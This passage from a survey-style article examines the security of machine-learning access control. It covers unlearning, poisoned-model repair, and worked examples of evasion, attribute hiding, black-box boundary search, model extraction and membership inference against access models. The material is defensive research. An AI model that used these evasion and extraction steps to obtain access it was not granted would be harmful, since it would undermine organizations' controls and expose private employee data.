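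Suppose the company revokes Alice's access to the invoices in March, and fine-tuning lowers her score for them from 0.9 to 0.2. In June, the company gives HR staff access to a new set of documents and fine-tunes the model on 200 tuples, nearly all permits. None of the tuples involves the invoices, but training on them raises the scores of HR staff in general. If Alice's log-odds for the invoices rise by 1.6, her score goes from 0.2 to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, she can open the invoices again, although nobody decided to restore her access and she may not know that she has it.

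A revocation is especially easy to lose because it contradicts older records. Retraining from scratch can undo it too. If the data still contain 50 permits from Alice's time in sales and only one later denial, and the network's inputs are the same for all 51 records, the network would give the request a score of 50/51, or 0.98. The company therefore also has to remove or relabel the old permits.

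Average figures can hide such losses. A model that makes the same decision as before on 99% of 26,000 old tuples has changed 260 decisions. If the company has made 300 revocations, most of them could be among those 260. A better safeguard is to keep a list of every revocation and test the new model on all of them after each update. Any unexpected permit should stop the release. The test takes little computation, but it covers only the requests on the list, so a new employee with attributes similar to Alice's could still get access.

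Fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new records also reduces forgetting, though it takes longer as the old records accumulate. *Optimizing Machine Learning Based Access Control Administration Through Data Distillation* (2025) applies data distillation, which could shorten the process. This technique condenses a large dataset into a much smaller synthetic one meant to train a similar model. Reducing 26,000 tuples to 500 would make each update much faster. However, a single revocation has little influence on a summary of 26,000 records, so the company should still test the revocations separately. A synthetic record may also combine information from many people, which makes it hard to trace to an approver or to remove if one of its sources is found to be false.

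### Machine unlearning as repair

Machine unlearning aims to produce the model that would have resulted without certain records in the training data. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, traces much of the interest to privacy laws that let people have their data erased. Deleting a record from the database doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Unlearning methods can also help a company reverse a policy or repair a poisoned model.

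Unlearning methods are compared against a model retrained from scratch on the remaining records. Exact unlearning meets that standard by using a faster way to retrain. Approximate unlearning changes the model's parameters directly and tries to get close to the retrained model.

The earlier paper *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, an exact method. Like the voting defence against poisoning, it trains a separate model on each group of records. The company trains each model in stages and saves a copy after each one. To remove a record, it retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last copy saved before the record was added. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. On ImageNet, a harder image task, it was 1.36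 times as fast and lost a little accuracy.

Shopping records are the closest of these to access control data, but the speed-up may be smaller for repairing a poisoned model than for removing one person's record. In the backdoor example, about 48 of the attacker's 60 records go into the training set. If the company has assigned them at random to 20 groups, they will affect about 18 groups on average, and nearly every model will need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data by how likely records are to need removal. A company could put all of an approver's records in the same group, so that removing a dishonest manager's approvals means retraining only one model. That manager would also influence only one of the 20 votes. However, each model would then have little training data from departments in other groups, so its votes on them would be less reliable.

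An approximate method comes with no such direct comparison, so researchers have tried to prove how close it gets. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) gives the formal definition of certified removal. Training involves random choices, so each procedure produces a range of possible models. Let *p* be the probability that retraining without the deleted records gives a model with some property, and *q* the probability that unlearning does. Removal is ε-certified if, for every possible property,

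e^(−ε) *p* ≤ *q* ≤ e^ε *p*.

A weaker version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, allows a small additional difference, δ.

Suppose the property is that the model lets Alice read the invoices, and 1% of retrained models would have it. With ε = 0.1, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models can have it. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7%. The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and neither has to match the intended policy. If the company deletes only half the false records and a retrained model would still grant Alice access because of the other half, the unlearned model can also grant it and remain certified.

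The proof may also not apply to the file the company deploys. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that guarantees describe a mathematical object, whereas software produces a model with rounded numbers. The paper proposes checking the file before release. A file that does not clearly pass stays out of use until somebody repairs it and it passes.

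*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that SISA can also lose its guarantee if the choice of deletions depends on earlier versions of the model. Someone who observes those versions might work out which records share a group and delete them selectively. The remaining groups would then differ from the random groups that fresh training would create. The proof uses an artificial model that looks up its training records, so it doesn't show that the effect is large in practice. But a company that repairs an access control model will nearly always choose deletions in response to the model's decisions, because it starts from a decision that looked wrong.

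Attackers can also exploit deletion requests. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoning that increases the computation needed for certified unlearning. Each approximate deletion can add some error, and once the total exceeds a set limit, the company has to retrain from scratch. An attacker can supply records designed to push the error past that limit when he asks for their deletion. Deletion could also produce a false permit. A mined rule with 12 surplus permits and five correct denials has a confidence of 71%, which is below an 80% threshold. If a privacy request removes two of the denials, the rule's confidence rises to 80% and the miner adopts it.

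The most direct work on unlearning for access control comes from one group. *Effective Machine Learning-based Access Control Administration through Unlearning* (Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2023) applied it to the administration of learned policies. The group's later paper, *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration* (2025), examines exact and approximate methods on real-world data, with a model that works alongside manually written policies. It reports that unlearning was effective and secure both for returning to an earlier policy and for fixing vulnerabilities that appear while a model is in use. This is encouraging for planned changes, because a company that reverses last month's policy knows which records introduced it and can remove exactly those.

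### When nobody knows which records were bad

After an attack, the company may know only that something is wrong. Unlearning doesn't identify the records to delete, so someone first has to find evidence of which ones to remove.

One false permit may be enough for an auditor to find the others, because access records contain few categories and the auditor can search the training data for permits that share the suspicious values. In the Leeds example, searching for the three values together would find all of the attacker's records. If the false permits came from one manager who has approved 400 requests, the company could delete all 400, but perhaps only 60 were false. The other 340 may include the only examples of some legitimate permissions, and deleting those examples would cause false denials.

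Li and colleagues describe a repair that worked without a list of bad records. Attackers had poisoned Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, with samples whose features appeared in no harmless sample. The defenders used a statistical test to find features that were poor evidence for either class, then made the model unlearn them. The detector recovered almost completely. But the test examined one feature at a time, so a similar test could easily miss the backdoor, because being in Leeds, being on secondment and working at night are ordinary features that are dangerous only in combination.

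Other methods reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. BAERASER, which Li and colleagues also describe, uses a second model to generate likely triggers. It then trains the original model to increase its loss on inputs that contain them, until that model no longer gives the attacker's answer. In access control, this method would face the same difficulty as the search for suspicious pairs and triples, because many combinations properly turn a refusal into a permit. If it mistook one of these for a trigger, the repair would remove legitimate access.

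The company could also fine-tune the model on correct denials for the request that exposed the problem. This is quick, but it may fix only that request and leave the trigger working for other resources.

Deleting records won't remove a fault that came from a tampered library or pretrained weights. The company then has to retrain from the beginning with software it trusts. It can't save time by starting from SISA's stored copies, because the tampered program may have produced those too.

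## Changing attributes to obtain a wrong decision

Even a model trained from scratch on clean records can make a wrong decision if an attacker changes the attributes it receives. This attack, called evasion, does not alter the training records or the model file. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) presented an early version that uses a classifier's gradient to find the most useful changes. The paper simulated attackers with increasing knowledge of the system and increasing ability to alter samples. In access control, attackers are usually limited more by their ability to alter the input than by their knowledge of the system, because most of an employee's attributes are stored in databases that she cannot edit.

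### Why small changes matter less than in images

An attack on an image classifier typically makes many changes that are too small for a person to see. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the formula for one widely used attack, projected gradient descent. It starts near the original input *x* and repeats this step:

new *x* = Clip(*x* + α · sign(∇*L*))

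The gradient ∇*L* of the loss shows which way to change each input value to make the answer worse, and the attack changes every value by a small amount α in that direction. The Clip operation then keeps each value within a fixed distance of its original value. In a photograph, that distance might be a few shades of grey.

An attack that changes an access request is limited by which attributes the attacker can change and whether the changed record is valid. The size of the change matters less than it does in an image, because most of the numbers in a request stand for categories and nobody looks at them to see whether they seem right. For example, an employee can easily double her number of logins, which is a large change, but may be unable to alter a single digit of her clearance level.

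The size of a change can still matter if a person reviews requests, since an auditor might well ask why somebody suddenly logs in 200 times a day. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), a study of attacks on tabular data (records arranged in columns, like those in access control), makes the same point about systems where human operators check the model's decisions.

### An example with four attributes

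Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It adds up weighted attributes to get a score *z*, then converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose a company uses this model to control access to a project's design files:

*z* = −4 + 3·clearance + 2·member + 1.5·logins + 1·declared skill

Clearance is 1 if the person has a security clearance and 0 otherwise. Member is 1 if they are on the project team. Logins measures how often they use the project's systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Declared skill is 1 if their profile lists a skill the project needs. The model permits a request if the probability is at least 0.5, which is the same as a score of at least 0.

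Mira is on the team but has no clearance, and the intended policy forbids her to open the files. With logins at 0.2 and no declared skill, she scores −1.7, a probability of 0.15, and the model denies her access. She then logs in every day until her logins value reaches 1, and adds the skill to her profile. Her score rises to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, so the model grants her access. She does this without knowing the formula or persuading anyone to edit a database.

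If the company verifies skills and Mira doesn't have this one, her declared skill stays at 0. Her score then can't rise above −0.5, however often she logs in. At that score the probability is 0.38, and the model still refuses her.

| Mira's record | Clearance | Logins | Skill | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.7 | 0.15 | deny |
| Logins and skill raised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | permit |
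| Skill verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | deny |
| Smallest change that works | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 0.50 | permit |

A method designed for images would produce the last row. It keeps Mira on the team and finds the smallest change to her record that makes the model permit the request. Most of the change goes into clearance because that attribute has the largest weight, but a clearance of 0.42 is impossible. If the clearance is set back to 0, the score falls to about −1.25 and the model refuses the request. Mira's own method moves the record more than two and a half times as far, but it gets the request permitted.

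The company can calculate the highest score that someone like Mira could reach. A team member without clearance has a score of −2 from the attributes she can't change and can add at most 2.5 through logins and skill, so her highest possible score is 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62. A team member with clearance always scores at least 1, which is a probability of 0.73. If the company raised the threshold to 0.7, the model would refuse every uncleared team member and still admit every cleared one. It would also refuse some cleared people outside the team whom it admits now.

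A neural network has no such simple sum, but the company could test every version of a record that a user could create. If a user can change two attributes with 50 possible values each, her record has 2,500 versions. For 5,000 users and ten sensitive resources, the company would need to test 125 million requests, which a small network could probably score in a reasonable time. The company would then have tested everything that an attacker who can change only those two attributes could try. A third attribute with 50 values would raise the total to more than six billion.

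### Records that could exist

Research on attacks against tabular models has gradually moved from small changes to feasible ones. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, considers three kinds of constraint on these changes. The attacker cannot change some features, such as age or blood type. Others must stay within a permitted range or format. Related features must also have values that are consistent with each other. The review found 13 studies that covered all three constraints, five that covered only range and format, and five that covered only relations between features.

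An employee can't change some attributes, such as her joining date, at least without help. Her department must be one the company has. If the payroll department exists only in London, a record that puts a payroll clerk in Leeds is invalid, even though both values are valid on their own.

One-hot encoding, which represents a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, causes trouble for attacks that make small changes. To move someone from sales to HR, an attacker has to change one position from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If both change only slightly, sales still has the larger value. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) checked whether four standard attacks altered features such as race, sex and marital status, which it treated as unchangeable. It found that some of the attacks could not change these one-hot encoded features, while another, DeepFool,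 did change some. The attacks that could not change race or sex had no rule against doing so, and they would be equally unable to change a department, even if an HR clerk were willing to alter the record for the attacker.

*CaFA* (2025) builds constraints into the attack. It takes format rules from the encoding, such as the rule that a person has exactly one department, and learns relations between attributes from the dataset. It expresses these relations as denial constraints, which specify conditions that must not occur together. In the payroll example, a denial constraint would rule out any record with department "payroll" and site "Leeds".

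Learning constraints from data can make a system look safer than it is. A program might rule out the trigger from the backdoor example, a night worker on secondment in Leeds, because no employee has that combination of attributes, even though an attacker could still enter it. According to the literature review, incomplete or poorly specified constraints can let invalid records through or rule out too many possibilities. For access control, the HR system's validation rules are a better source of constraints than past records because they determine what the attacker can enter.

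*Constrained Adaptive Attack* credits Kireev and colleagues with another approach, which weighs the cost of changing each feature against the benefit. This suits access control well. Mira can edit her profile in a minute, but persuading an HR clerk to change her department could require a bribe and would create a witness, so she would do it only for a file that is worth a lot to her.

The company can also look for invalid or unusual records. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) studies whether altered records remain coherent and considers anomaly detection as a way to catch those that don't. Such a detector might well flag a payroll clerk in Leeds. It would have much more trouble flagging Mira, because the company expects a team member to log in often and have a relevant skill.

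### Hiding an attribute

An attacker can also gain access by withholding an attribute that counts against them. *Machine Learning in Access Control* includes such attribute hiding among the threats to learned access decisions.

Suppose the company adds a fifth attribute, suspended, to the design-file model, with a weight of −5. Omar has a clearance and is on the team, with logins at 0.2 and no declared skill. These attributes give him a score of 1.3, but he is suspended, so his score drops to −3.7 and the model refuses his request. If the message to the decision point leaves out his suspension and the encoding program replaces missing values with 0, his score returns to 1.3, which gives a probability of 0.79, and the model permits his request.

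The *Authorization API* standard sets the decision to false if an evaluation ends in an error, but a missing attribute does not necessarily cause one. The model receives a row of zeros in its place and still calculates a score. Omar may not need to tamper with anything, since the link to the HR database might be down.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured a similar failure in a layer of fixed rules that refuses certain requests whatever the model decides. The rules failed mainly by letting requests through when attributes were missing, and they missed 59.8% of the requests they should have refused. The researchers wrote the tested policy themselves, so this figure isn't an estimate for real companies. They conclude that the exposure lies in the integrity of the input and not in the learned model, and Omar's case supports this. Replacing the logistic regression with a better classifier would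 make little difference to him if the system never received his suspension.

A safer design refuses any request that lacks the attribute. This could lock out every doctor in a hospital when a database fails, so an organization might make an exception for a few emergency operations and have somebody review them afterwards. The organization could also replace "suspended" with "in good standing", which adds to the score of people who have it, so Omar would gain nothing by withholding it.

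### The 2022 attack on learned authorization

A 2022 attack study by Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu was for several years the main experiment on evasion in learned authorization. They trained ResNet networks on two synthetic access control systems and assumed a white-box attacker. Their attack adapts Ballet and colleagues' method for tabular data. It starts with a request *x* that the network refuses and searches for a change *r* that makes the network permit the request.

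The search minimizes an objective function with two parts. In outline, the version without a constraint is:

*L*(*x* + *r*, permit) + λ‖*r*‖

The first part is the loss with "permit" as the desired answer, so it gets smaller as the network comes closer to granting the request. The second part is the size of the change, weighted by λ. The program uses gradient descent and clips the inputs to the range 0 to 1.

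The other version adds what Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu call an accessibility constraint, because some attributes are harder for an attacker to reach than others:

*L*(*x* + *r*, permit) + λ‖*a* ⊙ *r*‖

Here *a* contains a weight for each input, and ⊙ denotes multiplying each change by its weight. A high weight increases the penalty for changing an attribute, so the search tends to change other attributes.

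Making some attributes harder to change reduced the attack's success rate from more than 95% to an average of 75% on one system, and from more than 98% to an average of 79% on the other. The constraint therefore stopped about one attack in five.

These figures show that an attacker who knows all of a network's settings can easily mislead it, even when it has learned the policy well. They are less useful for estimating what a real employee could do, because the accessibility constraint penalizes changes but doesn't forbid them. For Mira, for example, it might give clearance a weight of 0.7, logins 0.4 and skill 0.3. Each point added to her score would then carry a penalty of about 0.23 through clearance (0.7/3), 0.27 through logins and 0.30 through skill. Clearance has the highest weight but still carries the smallest penalty per point, even though Mira can't change her clearance in reality.

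Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu also set the weights by correlation with the access decision. Correlation measures how well an attribute predicts the decision but doesn't take into account who can edit it. For example, declared skill may predict access very well in a company where most people are honest, even though anyone can change it in a minute. Office location may predict almost nothing, but only HR can change it. The company could get much better weights by asking the people who run each database who can edit it.

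Clipping attribute values to between 0 and 1 can also leave an invalid record. Suppose a person in HR has the values 0, 1 and 0 for sales, HR and finance, and the attack changes them to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. These values are within the limits, but they put her partly in three departments. No HR database could hold this record, and choosing the largest value puts her back in HR. If an attack counts as successful whenever the network's decision changes, some of the successes may be records that nobody could submit.

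A stricter test would hold constant every attribute that the attacker can't edit and let the others change only to valid categories. The success rate could be far below 75% for an ordinary employee, who controls few attributes, and above 75% for an HR administrator with access to the right fields. Nobi and colleagues' earlier experiment with replaced values had the advantage that every new value came from a real record in the dataset, although the combinations might still have been impossible.

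### Attackers who see only the answers

Few employees can inspect the model, but all of them can see whether a request succeeds. Balogun and colleagues found five deep learning models generally vulnerable to black-box attacks. They also criticize existing designs for ignoring structural constraints and the dependence of attributes on one another, and the 2022 attack has the same weaknesses. Their framework builds these constraints into the training objective, along with attribute weights and an allowance for attributes that change over time.

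Two of the five models were recurrent networks (a basic RNN and an LSTM), which were originally popular for sequences such as text. The others were a deep belief network, whose layers each learn patterns in the layer below; TabTransformer, which applies the design behind language models to tables; and DeepFM, which specializes in combinations of features. The deep belief network consistently performed best. Because all five models were vulnerable, a company can't expect to solve the problem by choosing a different kind of network. The result gives little information about how many attempts an employee would need or which fields she would have to control.

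Martínez Llamas, Van Hoof, Preuveneers and Joosen, from the group that studied unlearning for access control, presented *Adversarial robustness of machine learning-based access control* at the ARES security conference in 2025. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati cite the paper as showing that these models are vulnerable to adversarial attack, which they give as one reason to put fixed rules around a model.

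Research on other tabular classifiers suggests that hiding the model's score offers limited protection. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that needs only the model's final decision. It estimates which direction to move the input without using gradients, then searches repeatedly for the boundary where the decision changes. The attack handles both categorical and continuous values and succeeded on nearly the entire test set across a range of models.

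Mira's record illustrates the search for a boundary. Once she has declared the skill, the model refuses her with logins at 0.2 and permits her with logins at 1. A test halfway, at 0.6, is refused. The next two tests, at 0.8 and 0.7, are both permitted, so the boundary lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Three tests have narrowed the gap from 0.8 to 0.1 without any knowledge of the weights.

In a laboratory, the attacker can submit whatever record he likes and get an answer at once. In the design by Nobi and colleagues, the decision engine looks up the attributes in internal databases, so every test requires somebody to change the database first. Mira might need weeks to change her logins value. She would probably do better to forget the search, use the system more each week and try the file again every Friday. (An attacker could also use past answers to build a substitute model and run the search on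 that.)

Each failed attempt leaves a refusal in the log. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected this advantage for the defender. Most published attacks leave out the reconnaissance needed before fooling the model, which is often highly visible. Eykholt and colleagues show that simple detection methods can stop some existing attacks at this stage. A company could watch for someone who is refused a file, changes an attribute and tries the same file again. Many innocent people would also trigger this alarm, for example after correcting an outdated profile, so it should prompt a check rather than an automatic punishment.

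### An attack on a hospital's access monitor

Eykholt and colleagues illustrate their criticism with *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, a 2023 study of an attack on a hospital's monitoring system. The model under attack examined access logs and flagged unusual accesses for review, but did not permit or deny requests. The attacker was a dishonest nurse or doctor who wanted to open one patient's record and made additional requests to make that access look normal. The attack succeeded completely only if the monitor flagged neither the target access nor the covering requests.

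With the full access log, the attack succeeded for 77% of target accesses and 100% of covering accesses. With only partial knowledge of the log, these rates fell to 70% and 25%. The attacker could still often hide the target access, but the requests meant to cover it would frequently attract attention.

Even partial knowledge may be too generous an assumption. In the study by Eykholt and colleagues, one week of data contained an average of 82,498 accesses, 30% of which is 24,749. A physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140. The real number could be higher, because treating one patient can involve several accesses and staff can see some of what their colleagues do, but ten times as many would still be only 1,400. The study also assumed white-box access to the monitor. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a clinician would probably need help from the IT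 staff to get it, and that an insider with that access could bypass the monitor altogether.

The same objection applies to the 2022 attack on learned authorization, since an engineer with white-box access may be able to lower the threshold instead. White-box tests are still worth running because they can reveal a weakness that someone else might find by luck. However, their success rates don't measure an employee's chance of gaining unauthorized access.

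### Adversarial training

*Machine Learning in Access Control* discusses adversarial training as a possible defence. The training program takes a record labelled "deny", finds the change that would bring the model closest to granting it, and trains the model to refuse the changed version too. In symbols, it looks for settings that minimize

the sum over all records of max *L*(*x*′, *y*),

where *y* is the correct label and *x*′ can be any version of the record *x* that the attacker could create. The program searches again as training continues, because each change to the model may open a new way around it.

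Eykholt and colleagues call adversarial training the simplest method that measurably improves a model's accuracy under attack. Many alternatives turned out to rely on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, which stops attacks that follow gradients but is easy to get around.

In the design-file example, adversarial training would reduce the weights of the attributes that Mira can change. If it lowered the weight for logins from 1.5 to 1.1 and the weight for skill from 1 to 0.7, her highest possible score would be −0.2, and the model would refuse her. The change could also hurt honest users. A specialist who isn't on the team but has a clearance, the required skill and a logins value of 0.2 would see her score fall from 0.3 to −0.08, so the model would refuse her too.

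The result depends heavily on which attribute changes the program allows. Suppose it allows only small changes, as is common in image recognition, so that each of Mira's two editable attributes can rise by at most 0.3. Her score would reach only −0.95, so the program would find no successful attack and have little to correct. Mira could still gain access by raising both values to 1. Training on records that put people partly in three departments would be nearly as unhelpful, because it would teach the model to refuse requests that nobody can make.

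Adversarial training also fails if the attacker's altered record is identical to an honest person's. Suppose the policy admits 30 uncleared team members because they have the skill and use the project systems every day. If the training program adds 60 altered records with the same attributes and labels them "deny", a flexible network will learn a probability of access of 30/90, or 0.33, for all 90 records, and so refuse the 30 honest people along with the attackers. To tell them apart, the company needs either another attribute or better evidence for the attributes it already uses.

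Recent benchmarks could help researchers compare defences more carefully. *Tabular Bench (2024)* addresses the lack of a benchmark for the robustness of deep learning models on tabular data, and *TabAttackBench (2025)* tests five white-box attacks on four models and eleven datasets. A benchmark for access control would also need to record who can edit each attribute.

### Verified attributes

Verification addresses the problem more directly. If someone else has to confirm Mira's skill, she can't raise that part of her score just by typing in a new value. Verifying all eight attributes for 5,000 employees would take 40,000 checks, and many of the values have little effect on access to anything sensitive. The company can start with the attributes that employees can easily edit and that affect the most decisions.

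Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's threat model assumes that an attacker may manipulate any attribute that a trusted source hasn't attested. The store of attested attributes is then one of the components that the whole system has to trust. An HR clerk who can write false values into that store is more dangerous than one who can edit an ordinary profile, because other safeguards will accept whatever she enters.

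A value can also become wrong after somebody checks it but before the decision point uses it. If the decision point keeps a copy of each person's attributes for 24 hours, an employee who loses her clearance at 9 a.m. may keep her access until the next day. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati assume that this kind of delay, the reuse of old messages, and failures in the attestation system itself won't happen. Shorter storage times reduce the risk but increase the number of lookups.

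Verification does not prevent attacks that use attributes the attacker can make true. Mira's login count is accurate because she did log in every day. The error is treating frequent use as evidence that somebody should have access. The company could leave logins out of the model, limit their influence, or count only activity that somebody else assigned to her. Leaving them out would make the model somewhat less accurate if regular use does distinguish the people who need the files. But with logins fixed at 0.2, declaring the skill would raise Mira's score only to −0.7, so the model would refuse her even if nobody verified skills.

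### Monotonic models

In a monotonic model, raising a chosen input can never move the score in the wrong direction. The design-file model is monotonic in its original four attributes because all four have positive weights. This protects against users hiding those attributes, since a withheld attribute is replaced with 0, which can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The protection disappears when the company adds "suspended", which has a negative weight.

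The same guarantee doesn't protect against Mira, who gains access by raising her values. To stop her, the company would need a model whose score never rises when logins or declared skill rise. Such a constraint would work for an attribute that an attacker can move in only one direction. For example, an employee can easily add devices to her account but may be unable to remove them without an administrator. If extra devices can never raise her score, registering more won't help her.

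Mira can raise or lower her login count by using the system more or less. If the score never rises in either case, it can't depend on logins at all, so the company might as well remove the attribute. A monotonic design is also difficult to apply to categories, because "sales" is neither higher nor lower than "HR". With one-hot encoding, changing departments lowers one input and raises another, and the guarantee doesn't determine which effect will be larger. An attacker who changes her department can therefore still gain access, even if the model is monotonic in every input.

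## Learning the policy or private records from a model's answers

If Mira knew the model's weights, she could more easily plan how to get into the design files, and she may be able to work out some of the weights from the model's answers. Other people can use the same answers to learn the organization's policy, the records the model was trained on, or something private about a colleague.

A permit or deny answer rules out every policy that would have given the opposite answer. That is often very little, because most possible requests fail under most policies. A returned probability reveals much more. Suppose the company's system shows the model's probability with each answer, and Mira makes three requests while varying the two attributes she controls:

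| Mira's record | Answer | Probability | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins 0.2, no skill | deny | 0.154 | 0.2 |
| Logins 0.2, skill declared | deny | 0.332 | 0.3 |
| Logins 0.6, no skill | deny | 0.250 | 0.2 |

The three answers differ only in their probabilities, which Mira can convert to log-odds of −1.7, −0.7 and −1.1. Declaring the skill added 1, so its weight is 1. Raising logins by 0.4 added 0.6, so the weight for logins is 1.5. She now knows that if she declares the skill, the model will let her in once her logins value reaches two-thirds. She still can't find the weight for clearance, because she can't change her own clearance. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) describes early attacks that solved equations of this kind, using the high-precision confidence values that prediction services returned.

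An explanation can save her even this work. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have changed the decision, such as Mira's record with the skill and more logins. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of them, a single gradient revealed all the weights of a linear model. Some explanations are fairly safe, however, such as a refusal that lists the hardware key Alice needs, because she can use that information only if she has the key.

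### What an attacker can learn

Model extraction rebuilds a model, or the policy it holds, from its answers to queries. Someone who has stolen one hospital account could use the copy to find out which other account can open psychiatric records, then steal only that one. Researchers usually judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original. Like accuracy, fidelity can mislead in access control when a policy denies most requests. A copy that denied everything would agree with the E-Document policy on 94.5% of possible requests, but it would not show the thief which accounts have access.

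Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because models often respond differently to records they were trained on. Suppose a company's training data include everyone who requested the files of an internal fraud investigation. If a suspect learns that her assistant's record is among them, she may conclude that the assistant is helping the investigators. Nobi and colleagues' network doesn't receive user identifiers, so the attack could show only that somebody with the assistant's attributes was in the data, though in a small company that may be enough to identify the assistant.

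Model inversion recovers a person's attributes, either from the training records or from a request that the model has answered. An attacker may need little information to do this. For example, a colleague of Omar, the suspended member of the design-file project, might have a copy of the model and know Omar's clearance, team and habits. The colleague can then calculate that Omar should have access. If the real system refuses Omar, the most likely explanation is a suspension that HR meant to keep private.

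A stored explanation can reveal the suspension more directly. Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs. In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's attribute and the average. If 2% of employees are suspended and the weight is −5, Omar's report shows −4.9 for that input, while the report of an employee who isn't suspended shows 0.1. Anyone who reads the report in a help-desk ticket can therefore tell whether the employee is suspended.

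Oksuz and colleagues describe a more general attack by Luo and colleagues, who tested it on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker uses his own inputs to learn how attributes relate to Shapley values, then reconstructs other people's attributes from the Shapley values in their reports. Limiting queries gives little protection once such a report has leaked. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model may not be enough either, because other attributes can be correlated with it.

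### Learning a policy for an audit

Learning a policy by querying a system also has legitimate uses. Iyer (2023), in *Mining And Black-Box Learning Of Relationship-Based Access Control Policies*, points out that most systems have no clearly documented policy, and that a system may enforce something different from what is documented. An organization that wants to audit an old system, or move its policy to a new one, may have to learn the policy from the system's decisions.

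In *Learning Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Black-Box Systems*, Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2022) developed a method for learning policies that depend on chains of relationships. In their hospital example, Bob may open Alice's record because he treats Alice and she owns the record, which forms the chain "treats, owns". The method adapts Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an unknown set of rules from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular example is valid, and whether a complete draft of the rules is correct.

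To test a chain, the program finds two real endpoints, such as Bob and Alice's record, and sends the decision point a request for Bob to access the record. A refusal rules out every chain that connects the two, because any valid one would have given access. A permit can be ambiguous. For example, Daniel may open Bob's record, and two chains connect him to it. He assists Eve, who treats Bob, and he also assists Carol, who assists Bob. Only the chain through Eve is in the policy, but the permit doesn't show which chain gave him access. The program provisionally accepts the chain it was testing. Once its draft of the policy is complete, it checks the draft against more of the system's decisions and corrects any mistakes it finds.

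Iyer and Masoumzadeh tested the method on a simulated health records system and on Elgg, an open-source social network. The health system had 500 users and 480 resources, which gives 240,000 possible requests. The method learned the system's policy exactly with 40,862 requests, or 17% of the total. For Elgg, it used 15,670 of 235,200 possible requests and missed one rule, under which a user must be friends with two different people to see a comment, because it can't represent rules that require two chains at once. It granted no access that either system's policy forbade.

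These counts understate the number of queries needed, because they evidently leave out the program's checks of its drafts against every possible request. In a more realistic test on the health system, it checked a random sample instead. With about 20% of the possible requests in total, the learned policy was about 90% accurate, compared with 65% for a policy miner given the same data. Accuracy reached about 99% when the sample used for checking contained 40% of the possible requests. Iyer and Masoumzadeh also present 50% accuracy from a 1% sample as a sign of the method's power, but random guessing would be equally accurate.

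Both systems enforced written policies. A trained model would probably be harder to learn this way, because its decisions don't have to follow a short chain of relationships.

### Auditors and attackers

An auditor and an attacker can send identical requests, but they differ mainly in what the organization lets them do. The auditor can send requests on behalf of any user and has a map of who treats, assists or employs whom. A dishonest nurse with one account can make only 480 different requests in the health system, or 0.2% of the total. The answers she gets could still reveal the rules for other nurses, because the same chains of relationships apply to them, but not what an administrator can open.

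An attacker who controls an enforcement point is much closer to the auditor's position, because each message the enforcement point sends identifies the user. The attacker may also be able to reconstruct the map. In *Towards Automated Learning of Access Control Policies*, Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2023) propose a way to treat real web applications as black boxes and infer from them the data that policy learning needs.

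An organization can make an attack easier to recognize by giving auditors a separate copy of the decision point to query. A broad sweep of requests on the live system would then be suspicious, whoever sent it. The auditors' results also need protection, since anyone who stole them could learn the policy from them.

### Preparing an evasion on a copy

A black-box attacker can use a copy of the model to search for an evasion. He collects records with the answers they received, trains a substitute model on them, and tests changes to his own record on the substitute until it grants the request he wants. He then makes the same changes to his real record and sends one request. A monitor that looks for people who are refused, change an attribute and try again would record at most one failed attempt.

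This works only if the original model makes the same errors as the substitute. Suppose a colleague of Mira's trains a substitute on the answers that 20 team members received. It will probably learn that frequent logins help, because they do in the original, but it might also learn, by coincidence, to favour people who joined in May. An evasion based on logins would probably work on the real system, whereas one based on joining dates would fail.

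Duddu and colleagues report that attacks transfer better when the substitute resembles the original in behaviour, architecture and the distribution of its training data. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture could build several different substitutes and use only the changes that fool all of them.

Attacks computed on one kind of model can transfer weakly to another. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* computed small changes to images on a logistic regression and used them against a random forest. On one dataset, where each pixel could change by 1% of its range, the published figures imply that the random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The preprint tested this transfer only on images, though, and an employee who can change a whole category isn't limited to such small changes.

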